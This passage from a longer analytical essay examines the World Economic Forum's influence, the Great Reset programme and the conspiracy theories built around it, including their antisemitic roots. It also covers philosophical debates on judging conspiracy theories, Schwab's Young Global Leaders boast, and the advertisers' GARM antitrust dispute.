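The broker account has the best direct evidence, from people who made the introductions or watched them happen. It also fits the Forum's part in CEPI, the vaccine coalition. But the best account may depend on the scale of the influence being explained. The Forum could well determine which telecoms executives a minister meets while having almost no effect on whether telecoms companies are powerful.

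### What a borrowed phrase can prove

A government can adopt the Forum's vocabulary without changing anything else. A ministry might plan in 2014 to bring broadband to rural schools, then publish the same plan with the same budget in 2017 as its strategy for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. A researcher who searched official documents for the phrase would count this as a success for Schwab, even though the schools would have got the same broadband without him.

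A ministry could also have picked up the phrase by hiring consultants or copying a German programme, without sending its minister to Davos. A McKinsey guide that Calmettes and Pfister cite explains the phrase together with Germany's older "Industrie 4.0".

Summit declarations are especially weak evidence of influence, because governments that disagree about a great deal can all sign a sentence about new technology that commits them to very little. Song and Cheng present the BRICS group as an alternative to the Forum's kind of globalisation, yet Calmettes and Pfister include the group's 2018 declaration among their evidence for the Forum's influence. The five governments were evidently willing to use Schwab's slogan for their own purposes.

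A new label can still affect policy. It might bring the industry ministry into a decision that used to belong to the privacy regulator, or make a proposed ban look like a failure to keep up. Evidence of such an effect has to come from the policy itself. If a law relaxed the rules for companies testing products, and the clause doing so first appeared in a draft written at a Forum workshop, that would be better evidence than speeches about the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

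## The Great Reset and the claim of a secret plan

In June 2020 the Forum launched the "Great Reset", another slogan that politicians borrowed. This time, many people online took the borrowing as proof of a plot. The name now refers both to a recovery programme that the Forum published and to a conspiracy theory about the Forum's supposed secret aims. The two share little beyond the name and some quotations.

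### What the Forum published

On 3 June 2020 the Forum announced the Great Reset as the theme of its annual gathering in January 2021. Leaders would meet in Davos and online, with participants in 400 cities, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Great Reset* (2020). Schwab launched the theme with the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, who saw "a golden opportunity to seize something good from this crisis", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *'A golden opportunity'* (2020). The UN, the International Monetary Fund, Microsoft, Mastercard and BP welcomed the idea. The pandemic later forced the Forum to cancel the gathering.

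The programme had three aims: to have governments steer markets towards fairer outcomes, to direct recovery spending towards equality and the environment, and to use the technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for the public good. In *Now is the time for a 'great reset'*, Schwab (2020) called this the best chance to bring about stakeholder capitalism, which he had promoted since the 1970s. Naomi Klein, a left-wing Canadian writer, dismissed the programme as a "coronavirus-themed rebranding" of what the Forum was already doing, and the three aims support her view.

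The language was much bolder than the proposals. Schwab wrote that every industry "must be transformed", and in July he published a book with the economist Thierry Malleret that described economic, societal, geopolitical, technological and industrial resets. But in a syndicated column Schwab (2020) insisted that the reset was "not a revolution or a shift to some new ideology". People who read only the first statement could reasonably, and correctly, conclude that the Forum hoped the pandemic would change a great deal. The Forum's press office publicised that hope.

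### A theory with many versions

In the conspiracy theory, the pandemic is a route to authoritarian world rule, but the details vary. Christensen and Au (2023), in *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory*, looked for a definitive version and found none. In some versions the virus is a hoax, in others a weapon, and in others a real disease that the powerful exploited. Klein called this mixture a "conspiracy smoothie". People who believe the virus is a hoax can share a hashtag with people who believe it is a weapon, even though both beliefs cannot be true.

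The mildest version of the claim comes close to ordinary criticism. Klein herself had written a book about how companies and governments exploit disasters, and the Forum openly wanted to make use of the pandemic. The conspiracy theory adds that the Forum's published aims are a cover for a plan to end self-government. Its supporters seldom discuss the Forum's proposals on taxes or green investment, which suggests they don't think those proposals are sincere.

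### From Trudeau's speech to the Freedom Convoy

Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, told a UN conference in September 2020 that "this pandemic has provided an opportunity for a reset". He wanted to speed up existing efforts against poverty, inequality and climate change. Mentions of the Great Reset rose sharply after the speech, according to BBC researchers cited by Christensen and Au, and by mid-November a video of it had gone viral. Pierre Poilievre, then the Conservative opposition's finance critic, posted a video and a petition that month urging Canadians to "Stop the Great Reset". The Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, described the government's alleged plans as "a massive and risky experiment". It is normal for an opposition leader to criticise a spending programme this way, but conspiracy theorists could take both men's statements as confirmation of a secret plan.

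Christensen and Au collected about 16,000 tweets with the hashtag #StopTheGreatReset between 12 November 2020 and 20 February 2021, and selected 414 that linked to different articles, videos or images. Of the linked items, 59 came from well-known news organisations or the Forum. The rest came from partisan outlets, blogs, video channels and sources they could not identify.

They coded 355 right-wing or libertarian references and 163 left-wing ones, and some items contained both. Their article gives the ratio as just over three to one, but these counts give a ratio of about 2.2 to one. Right-wing publications sometimes borrowed left-wing arguments against big business, partly to mock the left. Some writers accused the Forum of "corporate communism", a phrase that can express opposition to both billionaires and socialists.

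The study is a good guide to what opponents of the Great Reset were sharing, but not to how many people believed that material. It covers only English-language material, and people who use a hostile hashtag are not typical of the public. Just eight of the selected tweets had more than 100 retweets or likes, though some of the videos they linked to had over 100,000 views.

The theory reached street protests in January 2022 with the Freedom Convoy, which began in opposition to vaccine mandates for truckers crossing the Canada-US border. Robinson and Watson (2025), in *Conspiracy theory, anti-globalism, and the Freedom Convoy*, report that 400 to 500 heavy trucks occupied central Ottawa for more than three weeks and that the crowd grew to an estimated 10,000. Protesters also obstructed at least 19 border crossings. Poilievre supported them, and smaller copycat protests took place from Paris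 to Wellington.

Robinson and Watson analysed 4,410 posts that mentioned the Convoy on 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum popular with the far right. They also read 518 items about the Convoy on the Canadian site Rebel News, 46 more on the Forum's Davos meetings, and ten on the American site Infowars. They found that the posts attacked the government's authority through three mechanisms:

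- Externalisation blames a domestic decision on foreigners. Posters attributed Canada's health rules to the Forum and the UN, although provincial governments had made many of them.
- Personification explains a complicated process by one person's will. One meme showed Schwab as Dr Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films, with Trudeau as his cat.
- Othering presents the supposed plotters as enemies of the nation, often in racist, antisemitic or homophobic terms.

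The first mechanism best explains why a Swiss foundation mattered to a dispute about truckers. Many Canadians supported the health measures, and elected governments had adopted them, so opponents could not easily call them undemocratic. But if Trudeau was really acting for Schwab, his election gave the measures little democratic legitimacy. Robinson and Watson chose sites where they expected to find such claims, so we cannot estimate from their study how many people in Ottawa believed them. Someone could oppose the mandates because of bodily freedom or lost income without having heard of the Forum.

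### How "you'll own nothing" became a slogan

The theory's best-known phrase is older than the pandemic. In 2016 Ida Auken, a Danish member of parliament who sat on one of the Forum's expert councils, wrote a short essay for the Forum's website. Its title welcomed readers to 2030 and continued, "I own nothing, have no privacy, and life has never been better". The narrator lives in a city where people borrow homes, cars, appliances and clothes from shared services, but worries about the loss of privacy. Auken later added a note, quoted in *Memeing the Great Reset* (Thomson, 2026), saying that the essay was not her utopia but a scenario "showing where we could be heading - for better and for worse".

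The Forum removed most of that ambiguity in 2018, when it published a video of predictions for 2030 in which a smiling man appears above the words "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy." The caption changed the "I" of Auken's fictional narrator to "you" and left out the narrator's doubts. Viewers who had never seen the essay could easily take it for a promise or a threat.

Some people objected to the essay well before the conspiracy theory existed. In 2017 a commentator for European Digital Rights, which campaigns on privacy, called it "chilling" and compared its centralised ownership to a benevolent dictatorship. That criticism was about the imagined city and did not depend on there being a hidden plan.

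After June 2020, opponents linked the phrase to the Great Reset, and Fox News and Sky News Australia helped to spread it. The published programme does not propose to reduce private ownership, and the Forum denied having any such goal. Its managing director, Adrian Monck, said it had taken down material related to the essay because of abuse and threats against Auken. The removal was understandable, but it probably looked like concealment to people who already suspected the Forum. People now use the phrase mostly to complain about companies, for example when a games publisher stops selling discs that customers can keep.

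### Technocracy according to its popular critics

Many believers call the system they fear technocracy. In the material that Christensen and Au studied, the word usually meant rule by technology and often appeared with "transhumanism", which the speakers understood as the corruption of human life by technical intervention. Videos aimed at followers of alternative medicine used both words and tended to avoid party politics. One responded to Bill Gates's purchases of American farmland by warning that billionaires had a "technocratic agenda" to replace real food with synthetic food that would make people weak. Harambam (2024) describes how spiritual seekers and right-wing populists in the Netherlands protested together because both thought that "technocratic global elites" had organised a scam.

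In books such as *Technocracy Rising* (2015), the American writer Patrick Wood traces the alleged plan to the 1930s, when Howard Scott's engineers proposed personal, non-transferable energy certificates that would have let officials record what each person consumed. In Wood's account, the plan survived the Depression and resurfaced with the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, who wrote in 1970 about a society transformed by electronics and then helped the banker David Rockefeller found the Trilateral Commission. Wood argues that the UN's sustainable development programmes continued the plan and that the Great Reset is its latest name. He sees technocracy as a rival to capitalism that would put managers in charge of allocating all resources and eliminate private property.

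On this view, digital identity and digital money supply what Scott lacked in the 1930s, a way to track every purchase on a continent. A single digital identity could connect a person's health records, travel and spending. A central bank digital currency could come with rules about what its holder may buy, where and by what date. Someone who refused a vaccine or used up a carbon allowance might then be unable to spend their money, and with no cash left they would have no other way to pay. Robinson and Watson found that the Convoy's online supporters expected both technologies, along with social credit scores, to be among the tools of the Great Reset.

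Thomson, an anthropologist, studied British activists who hold similar beliefs. His seminar paper draws on 20 interviews and on fieldwork online and at events from June 2022 to July 2023. The activists first came together to oppose lockdowns and vaccines, then began opposing digital identity, digital currencies and limits on driving. In 2023 he joined a march in Oxford against a county council plan to fine drivers who passed certain cameras without a permit. One speaker called the scheme part of the Forum's "endgame". The marchers saw the cameras and bollards as a continuation of the lockdowns under the name of climate policy.

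The most serious part of this case is what governments could do with such systems. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against the Convoy, and banks froze some participants' accounts. Two years later, a Federal Court judge ruled that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable. People who fear that the state might cut off a protester's money therefore have a real example. But the government did it through ordinary banks, without a digital currency or any help from the Forum, and Canadians could challenge it in court. The example supports strict legal limits on freezing accounts, whoever issues the money. Whether the Forum has advanced digital identity is a separate question that depends on the record of particular projects.

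### Real evidence and wrong conclusions

Much of the evidence cited by believers in a secret plan is genuine. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a pandemic exercise called Event 201, co-sponsored by the Forum and the Gates Foundation. The exercise imagined a new coronavirus, and a real one appeared in China within months. A popular film, *The New Normal*, presented the exercise in a menacing tone that suggested a rehearsal. The timing is striking, but a coronavirus was an unsurprising choice because coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–04 and the MERS outbreak that began in 2012, and CEPI had made MERS one of its first targets in 2017. People who prepare for disasters are also likely to have held an exercise shortly before one happens. Showing that the sponsors planned the pandemic would require evidence that they had the virus or knew of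 it in advance.

Believers also cite a 2017 recording of Schwab at Harvard, in which he claimed that the Forum had "penetrated the cabinets" of several governments through its Young Global Leaders, a programme for people likely to rise in politics and business. The activist Maajid Nawaz played the clip on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2022. The quote is genuine, and critics are entitled to ask what access the Forum gains through the programme. But the Forum chooses people who are already doing well, so some of them would have become ministers anyway. Schwab also had good reason to exaggerate his influence in front of an audience. The clip contains no instruction to a minister, so it doesn't show that ministers follow instructions, as the theory requires.

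Many people find it suspicious that governments used similar language. On Infowars in January 2022, Ezra Levant of Rebel News called it "sort of weird" that politicians in Britain, Canada and the United States all used the phrase "Build Back Better". They certainly copied one another, but the phrase was common in disaster relief long before 2020, including in UN documents. Countries also adopted similar health measures. Christensen and Au attribute this to health organisations sharing information, which would produce the same pattern as central planning. Differences between countries are therefore more informative. Sweden kept most of its primary schools open in spring 2020 while its neighbours closed theirs, which is hard to explain if one body was giving the orders.

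Sometimes a quotation is real but is missing its context. The World Economic Forum's *How the world can ‘reset’ itself after COVID-19* (2020) quotes Jennifer Morgan, then head of Greenpeace International, as saying "We set up a new world order after World War II". She meant the institutions of 1945, and went on to ask what people could now do differently. "New World Order" is also an old name for the supposed plot to create a world government, so a shortened version of her sentence could sound like an admission that the plot exists.

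Wood's history has a comparable problem. Brzezinski foresaw a more controlled society under an elite that claimed superior scientific knowledge, but he described it as a threat to liberal democracy. Wood's other links mostly rest on resemblance. Scott's engineers wanted to record consumption, which a digital currency could also do. But credit card companies and supermarket loyalty schemes can record it too, and few people would trace those to Scott. The UN's 2030 Agenda also fits badly with a plan to abolish property, because one of its targets is to give the poor equal access to owning and controlling property.

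In December 2021 the Dutch government released its correspondence with the Forum, and some of the documents called for the Netherlands to take a leading part in the Great Reset. These documents are far better evidence of attempted influence than a shared slogan, and critics can fairly object to the Forum promoting its programme to a government through private letters. However, the Forum had already announced the same goal in public.

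### The antisemitic history of the "globalist"

In ordinary use, a globalist is someone who favours international trade or cooperation. In conspiracy theories, the word often has an antisemitic meaning. Christensen and Au connect the "New World Order" to older stories in which Jewish "international bankers", above all the Rothschild family, control governments. The most notorious version is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903 and presented as the record of a Jewish plan for world domination. Newer stories add the financier George Soros, who is also Jewish, and Great Reset conspiracy theories often place him beside Schwab and Gates.

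Some posts make the connection openly. Monck traced the meme about owning nothing to a 4chan post that called the plan "The Jew World Order 2030". Robinson and Watson found posters writing "they" inside triple brackets, a code meaning that "they" are Jews. They also found the Great Reset mixed with the Great Replacement, a racist theory that elites are replacing white populations with immigrants. Patrick King, one of the Convoy's leaders, claimed that vaccination campaigns were meant to "depopulate the Anglo-Saxon race".

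Many people who share Great Reset material say nothing about Jews and may not know where the story comes from. Christensen and Au compare their case to a 1969 rumour in the French city of Orléans, studied by the sociologist Edgar Morin, that Jewish owners of fashionable dress shops were abducting young women. Morin's team concluded that the rumour expressed anxiety about youth culture and women's new freedom, and that an old prejudice had made Jews the villains. The pandemic caused new anxieties, and people could again explain them with the old plot. Part of the danger is that a story about a tiny group that secretly runs the banks, the press and every government is easy to turn against Jews, even when the first teller had only Schwab in mind.

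### Why people share it

The theory can survive contradictions partly because much of it spreads as jokes and images. At the Oxford march, Thomson met a man dressed as Schwab in black robes, who announced through a voice changer that he controlled the future. The robes parodied the academic dress Schwab had worn to receive an honorary doctorate in Lithuania. Other marchers queued for photographs and posted them online. Thomson argues that such parody makes a vague agenda concrete and lets people enjoy being in on the joke. It also helps them avoid both moderators and the label of "crazy conspiracy theorist", because parody is hard to refute.

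Venturini (2025), in *The Memeplex. The three regimes of online communication*, distinguishes conspiracy theories, which develop through linked texts, from "memeplexes", or complexes of memes. This distinction helps to explain why people can spread the hoax and bioweapon claims without reconciling them. *The Memeplex* (2026), a separate article in *New Media & Society*, applies the idea to the Great Reset. It maps which hashtags appeared together in 3.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2022 and argues that a platform's standard features can turn an institution's own messages into material for suspicion. People can also use hashtags to link two subjects without making an argument. Another Twitter study, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Global Conspiracies*, found that people initially used #mRNA to discuss science in 2020, but that conspiracy theorists had tied it to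 #greatreset by late 2022.

The Forum has struggled to respond. In a talk summarised by Bruns (2024) in *The Dynamics of the Right-Wing Critique of the World Economic Forum*, the media scholar Marc Tuters said that posts attacking the Great Reset often reach far more people than the Forum's own publications. Two years earlier, Tuters had argued that the Forum's attempts to regain control of the story only gave conspiracy theorists more material.

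But technical features cannot explain why people stay. *We, the conspiracy theorists* (2026), also in *New Media & Society*, examines 630 posts and their comments on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Users called themselves "critical thinkers", adopted the insult "conspiracy theorist" with some pride, and turned private troubles into a shared story. Bruns's *Understanding the Community Dynamics of Conspiracy Theorists* (2025) summarises a talk in which Stef Aupers presented an earlier stage of the work, covering about 560 posts. Aupers described an alliance between libertarians who fear central control and Christians who see signs of the end times. Members sympathised with each other over the cost of living and looked down on outsiders as "sheeple". A fact-check of Event 201 does not address these grievances or social ties, and someone who accepted it might lose friends.

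### How many people believe it

Christensen and Au cite two polls that suggest a large potential audience. In an American survey that the Pew Research Center published in June 2020, more than 70 per cent of respondents had heard the claim that powerful people planned the outbreak, and 36 per cent of those, or about a quarter of all respondents, thought it was at least probably true. In a 2021 survey for Elections Canada, 40 per cent agreed that a small group secretly manipulates world events and has caused certain major ones this way, including the pandemic.

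Neither question mentioned the Forum. Pew's respondents could hardly have been thinking of the Great Reset, because the Forum launched it the same month. The Canadian question combines a claim about the pandemic with a much broader one about world events. People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them. Some of the 40 per cent may have been thinking of the Chinese government, drug companies or nobody in particular.

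To measure belief in the Great Reset theory, pollsters would have to name the Forum and ask about several claims separately. They could ask whether people had heard of the Forum, whether they thought it had too much influence, and whether they believed it had planned the pandemic. Gleckman would presumably say that it has too much influence but did not plan the pandemic.

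## How scholars separate criticism of elites from conspiracy theory

Gleckman and people who believe in a secret plan agree that unelected people at Davos have too much power over governments. Scholars disagree about what justifies calling his view criticism and theirs a conspiracy theory, and a few doubt that the label "conspiracy theory" is much use.

### Popper and the unplanned result

The philosopher Karl Popper began the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, first published in 1945. He attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought this view had replaced an older belief in scheming gods, such as Homer's. Popper accepted that people conspire. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* explains, he thought few conspiracies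 succeed because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. One of his examples was a man who doesn't want to push up local house prices but does so by entering the market as a buyer. Popper thought social scientists should mainly study unintended effects of this kind.

Online retailers profited greatly from the 2020 lockdowns. On Popper's view, they gained because millions of people had to stay at home, and nobody needed to intend that gain. A believer in the secret plan may instead infer that the retailers, or their friends at Davos, arranged the lockdowns.

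Pigden (1995) argues in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that hardly anyone holds the theory Popper attacked. Even people who believed in a Jewish plot to rule the world thought the plotters needed banks and influence. Politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must think plots can fail. Popper was right that conspiracies do not explain everything, but that does not show that any particular conspiracy never happened. Pigden adds that a botched plan is still a plan, so "cock-up" and conspiracy are not really rival explanations.

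Some of Popper's defenders reply that he never meant to rule out particular plots and was criticising only social scientists who look only for intentions. If so, the two sides hardly disagree. Popper's argument still supports the modest rule that profiting from an event is weak evidence of having planned it.

### Judging the type or the case

Philosophers now argue mostly about whether being a conspiracy theory counts against a theory before anyone looks at the evidence. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides in 2010, as Dentith and Tsapos recount. Generalists think people can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones. Particularists deny this and want to judge each theory on its evidence.

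Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for a rule to identify unwarranted conspiracy theories in advance and concluded that there is none. Such theories usually contradict an official account, allege wicked motives and closely guarded secrets, connect seemingly unrelated events, and rely on stray facts that the official account leaves unexplained. But the real conspiracies in the Watergate and Iran-Contra affairs also had all these features.

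Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. A police officer stopped Timothy McVeigh, later convicted of the attack, in a car without licence plates, which seemed absurdly careless for a ringleader. There were also early reports that the federal firearms bureau had received a warning. According to one theory, which would explain both facts, the bureau had been watching the bombers, lost track of them and let McVeigh take the blame to hide its failure. Keeley answers that even the best theory should leave some data unexplained, because some of the data are bound to be wrong.

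Keeley thinks the trouble with a theory like this is that believers must distrust more and more people to maintain it. When the FBI investigated and reported no plot by the bureau, believers had to conclude that the FBI was part of it, and so were the reporters who found nothing. They end up distrusting almost everyone who could supply evidence, which leaves them little reason to believe anything. The theory of a staged pandemic has the same problem, because the plot would need the cooperation, or at least the silence, of both the Chinese and the American governments, each of which would have gladly exposed the other. Keeley does not share critics' common complaint that such theories cannot be refuted, since real conspirators do hide evidence, and investigators who insisted on a refutable theory might have stopped investigating Nixon too early.

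In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) defends particularism but accepts four grounds for suspicion. A theory may have gone a long time without gaining evidence, repeat a story that has already failed, go far beyond ordinary experience, or require silence from people who would gain by talking. These grounds help busy people decide what to look into first, but they do not show that a theory is false. Evidence can take years to appear, and Dentith points out that Keeley gave up on the conspiracy theory about the Oklahoma City bombing only four years after the attack.

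Cassam (2023) is a prominent defender of the generalist case in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* The official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed an al-Qaeda plot, yet few people would call it a conspiracy theory. Cassam reserves the term for theories that are speculative, contrary to accepted opinion, convoluted, amateurish and immune to counter-evidence. The reporters who exposed Watergate had a well-placed source, whereas most conspiracy theorists are amateurs joining up clues. He thinks it reasonable to start out suspicious of a theory and still examine the case for it, so he regards generalism and particularism as compatible.

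Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that if any theory about a secret plot counts as a conspiracy theory, then particularism is trivially true, because anyone who knows some history accepts a few such theories. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup likewise think that each side is correct given what it means by the term, but they also defend a more substantial version of the dispute. Noordhof (2025) takes a middle position in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifying four features that count against any theory that has them without condemning all conspiracy theories.

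Definitions can also decide the results of research in advance. Tsapos, in *What Is Interesting about Conspiracy Theories?*, objects that some psychologists define conspiracy theories as implausible, which guarantees that belief in them will look irrational. A well-known 2012 study reported that people who thought Princess Diana had faked her death also tended to think that somebody had murdered her. Cassam cites it as evidence that people accept contradictory theories. But people can give some credence to two rival explanations without believing both, and Tsapos reports that work published in 2023 undermined the study's conclusion. Someone who shares both the hoax and the bioweapon versions of the Great Reset theory may likewise be unsure.

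### Sociologists and hidden causes

Sociologists have an interest in this boundary because, like conspiracy theorists, they explain events by causes that most people do not notice. The French sociologist Luc Boltanski explored this resemblance in *Mysteries and Conspiracies* (2014), a study of detective and spy stories. These genres, the psychiatric idea of paranoia and sociology all took shape in the decades around 1900, and Boltanski argued that they share a suspicion that the visible order of society hides another one.

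When sociologists write that "capital" wanted a law, they may sound like conspiracy theorists if they name the people who arranged it. But without names, other researchers will find the explanation hard to check. Theorists of a transnational capitalist class face this problem when they write about the Forum.

Bruno Latour, another French scholar, worried that academics like himself had made matters worse. He had spent years showing how much work and negotiation go into establishing a scientific fact. In a 2004 essay, *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, he noted that people were using similar arguments to cast doubt on global warming. A neighbour in his village thought him naive for believing that terrorists had carried out the attacks of 2001. Latour thought conspiracy theories uncomfortably resembled popular versions of social critique, since both begin with disbelief and then invoke powerful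 agents working out of sight.

He wanted critics to describe in more detail how things are put together instead of just announcing what lies behind them, though he did not conclude that they should trust the authorities. By the standard of detailed description, Garsten and Sörbom's account of who received invitations and what those guests hoped to get from them is better criticism than the claim that Davos "really" serves capital.

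Naomi Klein had a more personal reason to separate criticism of the Forum from conspiracy theory, because believers in the Great Reset plot could easily mistake her book on the exploitation of disasters, *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), for support. She tried to do so in an article for *The Intercept* in December 2020. She objected that the Forum was publicly presenting the goodwill of very rich people as a solution to problems they had helped to cause. The conspiracy theory made this objection harder to hear, because anyone who criticised Davos now risked sounding like a conspiracy theorist. Klein's distinction between open and hidden action works well for the Great Reset, which the Forum promoted in press releases. It is less helpful for the Forum's closed sessions, which a critic may have good reason to ask about.

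In *Doing Conspiracy Theory*, Kumkar, Speck and colleagues (2026) follow Boltanski in treating conspiracy theory as a form of social critique that people produce together. They set aside whether the theories are true and ask what somebody achieves by voicing one to a colleague, a friend or a crowd. They propose studying this at five levels: social structure, milieus, organised scenes, conversations and individual psychology. One reason is that surveys of belief may be a poor guide to who takes part. Belief tends to be more common among people with little education, but a substantial share of the active participants in protests against Covid rules in German-speaking countries had degrees. In Germany, supporters of both the Greens and the right-wing populist AfD were over-represented.

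The article is a plan for research with no new findings, but its approach could explain much about events such as the Oxford march. A researcher might learn that a man who says Schwab controls the traffic cameras is mostly angry with a council that ignored him. His complaint about the council may be fair even though his claim about Schwab is false, and someone has to judge the two separately.

Knasmüller and Brunner, in *On “Everyday Conspiracist Reasoning” and Its Radicalization*, argue that suspicion rooted in everyday experience can turn during a crisis into "vocal conspiracism", which takes over a person's whole view of the world. They add that this conspiracism can later recede. Their argument is theoretical, but if it is right, it makes more sense to classify individual claims than to label people as conspiracy theorists.

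### Silencing critics and excusing hatred

In the 1980s the British government went to court in Australia to stop *Spycatcher*, a book by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. Wright's lawyer, Malcolm Turnbull, suggested to the cabinet secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, that ministers had earlier let a friendlier author publish a book about an alleged Soviet spy so that the story would come from someone they trusted. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it. Pigden, who recounts the exchange, thinks Turnbull was probably right. Armstrong's answer could convince only people who already thought it was silly to allege a conspiracy.

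In *Separating the Wheat From the Chaff*, Hesselbein (2026) raises a broader version of this worry, that authorities may dismiss every objection to vaccines as irrational, including reasonable questions about how close drug companies are to their investors. The article also links the label to technocracy, because governments that see the public as misinformed have another reason to leave decisions to experts. To show that suspicion is often sensible, Hesselbein lists real scandals such as the collapse of Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These are good reasons to distrust powerful organisations. But researchers who measured the exhaust of moving cars did much to expose Volkswagen, which tends to support Cassam's view that finding a conspiracy takes expertise or access.

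Cassam worries that lenient scholars become "conspiracy apologists". He argues that most conspiracy theories work as political propaganda, whether or not the people spreading them are sincere. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* helped justify massacres, and he thinks weighing the forgery's "merits" misses its purpose. Drawing on the psychologist Jovan Byford, he adds that even theories that avoid mentioning Jews belong to a tradition shaped by antisemitism.

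Other minorities are at risk too. After a knife attack killed three girls in England in July 2024, false claims that the attacker had crossed the Channel in a small boat helped set off racist riots, according to Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship*. They also recognise that theorising about conspiracies can give marginalised people a community and a way to challenge power.

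Hesselbein believes that conspiracy theories mostly come from relatively powerless people and target powerful ones, and treats antisemitic theories as an important exception. That exception is especially relevant to stories about "globalists", where a speaker may feel powerless and sincerely believe he is attacking the powerful while repeating a story about a minority. Cassam's argument can go too far in the other direction, because fair criticism of banks and international bodies inevitably shares some words with antisemitic propaganda. Condemning criticism for that resemblance alone would rule out legitimate questions, such as who funds Davos.

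### Five questions to ask about a claim

No test can do in advance what Keeley found impossible. But the arguments above suggest some questions to ask about any claim of elite influence:

1. Did the alleged action take place openly or in secret? A secret action may be real, but showing it takes more than a published programme.
2. Does the claim rely on people pursuing their various interests, or on a master plan? Popper's argument counts mainly against the plan.
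3. Is there a named mechanism, such as a payment, a draft, an instruction or a job offer, that others can look for?
4. Does the claim allow for plans that fail and for powerful people who disagree?
5. What evidence would make its supporters change their minds, and how have they responded to such evidence so far?

No single answer is decisive. An accurate account of Watergate has to allege secrecy and a plan, so it looks suspect on the first two questions. It does well on the others, because reporters could trace the money, the cover-up failed, and Nixon's tapes could have cleared him but did not. The last question probably matters most, because it can distinguish accounts of real conspiracies from theories like those Keeley describes, in which the plot keeps growing.

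### Schwab's boast about cabinets

Schwab made his remark about penetrating cabinets in a public conversation with the political adviser David Gergen at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2017, which the school recorded on video. He said he had been at a reception for Trudeau the day before, and that at least half of the Canadian cabinet were Young Global Leaders. He added that the same was true in Argentina.

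The evidence does not support his figure for Canada. The cabinet had about 30 members, so at least 15 would need to have attended the programme. Public biographies point to only a handful, including Scott Brison, then president of the Treasury Board, and François-Philippe Champagne, then the trade minister. Schwab also counted Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin among the alumni. The programme was for people under about 40, and both were over 50 when it admitted its first class in 2005, though Merkel had belonged to an earlier Forum programme.

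People have based at least three claims on this recording. The mildest is that the Forum seeks out likely future ministers in order to have friends in government. Schwab said as much in public, the motive is ordinary, and the Forum has clear means of doing it through selection, shared events and later invitations. The claim also allows for failure, because some members will never hold office and others will lose interest. This is fair criticism, and the recording is good evidence for it even though Schwab got the number wrong.

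A stronger claim is that membership changes what ministers do, for example by making them readier to let companies help write rules for artificial intelligence. This is also legitimate criticism, but the recording hardly supports it, because members may have agreed with the Forum before they joined. As with guests at Davos, testing the claim requires comparing members with similar politicians whom the Forum never chose, preferably on votes or decisions from before and after the members joined. In Canada, Jagmeet Singh, who led the left-wing New Democrats, and the Conservative Michelle Rempel Garner both belonged to the programme, so any effect is evidently too weak to make its members agree.

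The third claim, that these ministers take orders from the Forum, requires a hidden chain of command, and the recording contains no evidence of one. Party rivalry among the members also counts against the claim. Believers can dismiss the rivalry as staged, but then they are discounting one of the few facts that could refute the claim, and they will soon have to include the opposition parties in the plot.

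### Advertisers and the Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) is a harder case because its opponents alleged a conspiracy in the legal sense. American antitrust law forbids companies from conspiring to restrain trade. Under the broad definition Dentith prefers, any lawyer who brings such a case is proposing a conspiracy theory, and the court will judge it on the evidence.

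The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association of large companies, founded GARM in June 2019, three months after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content so that advertisers could tell online platforms what they did not want their ads to appear beside. In January 2020 the Forum adopted GARM as a flagship project of its media work and promoted it at Davos. The Forum therefore had a real connection to GARM, but the federation had created it and continued to run it and employ its staff.

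The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee investigated GARM and published a staff report, *GARM's Harm*, in July 2024. It concluded that GARM had probably broken antitrust law by coordinating boycotts, citing evidence that included internal emails. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, one member company told GARM that it had stopped paid advertising there on GARM's recommendation. GARM's leader later boasted about how far the platform's revenue had fallen short of forecasts. In another email, an advertising executive who helped steer GARM wrote that colleagues had disliked the ideology of the right-wing site Breitbart and had watched it closely until it broke the rules.

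The federation replied that GARM's standards were voluntary and that each company decided for itself where to advertise. Democrats on the committee argued that companies are free to avoid content they dislike. Both replies have some force, since a company can choose not to advertise beside violent content without being part of a conspiracy. But they do not fully explain the emails, which suggest that at least some of the people involved discussed particular outlets and took pleasure in the results.

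X sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024, about a month after announcing that it had rejoined GARM. Within days the federation closed GARM, denying any wrongdoing and saying the legal fight had drained its resources. X later dropped Unilever from the case and added other companies. A federal judge in Texas reportedly dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. Such a ruling would leave open whether the advertisers had coordinated. Separately, in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that the merged company would not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics.

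Judged by the five questions, the allegation that advertisers coordinated looks more like criticism than conspiracy theory, whatever the courts decide. Part of the conduct was private, but investigators obtained documents. The motives were ordinary, a mixture of commercial caution and political dislike. The mechanism was a shared standard backed by a great deal of advertising money, and both sides could identify evidence that would strengthen or weaken their case.

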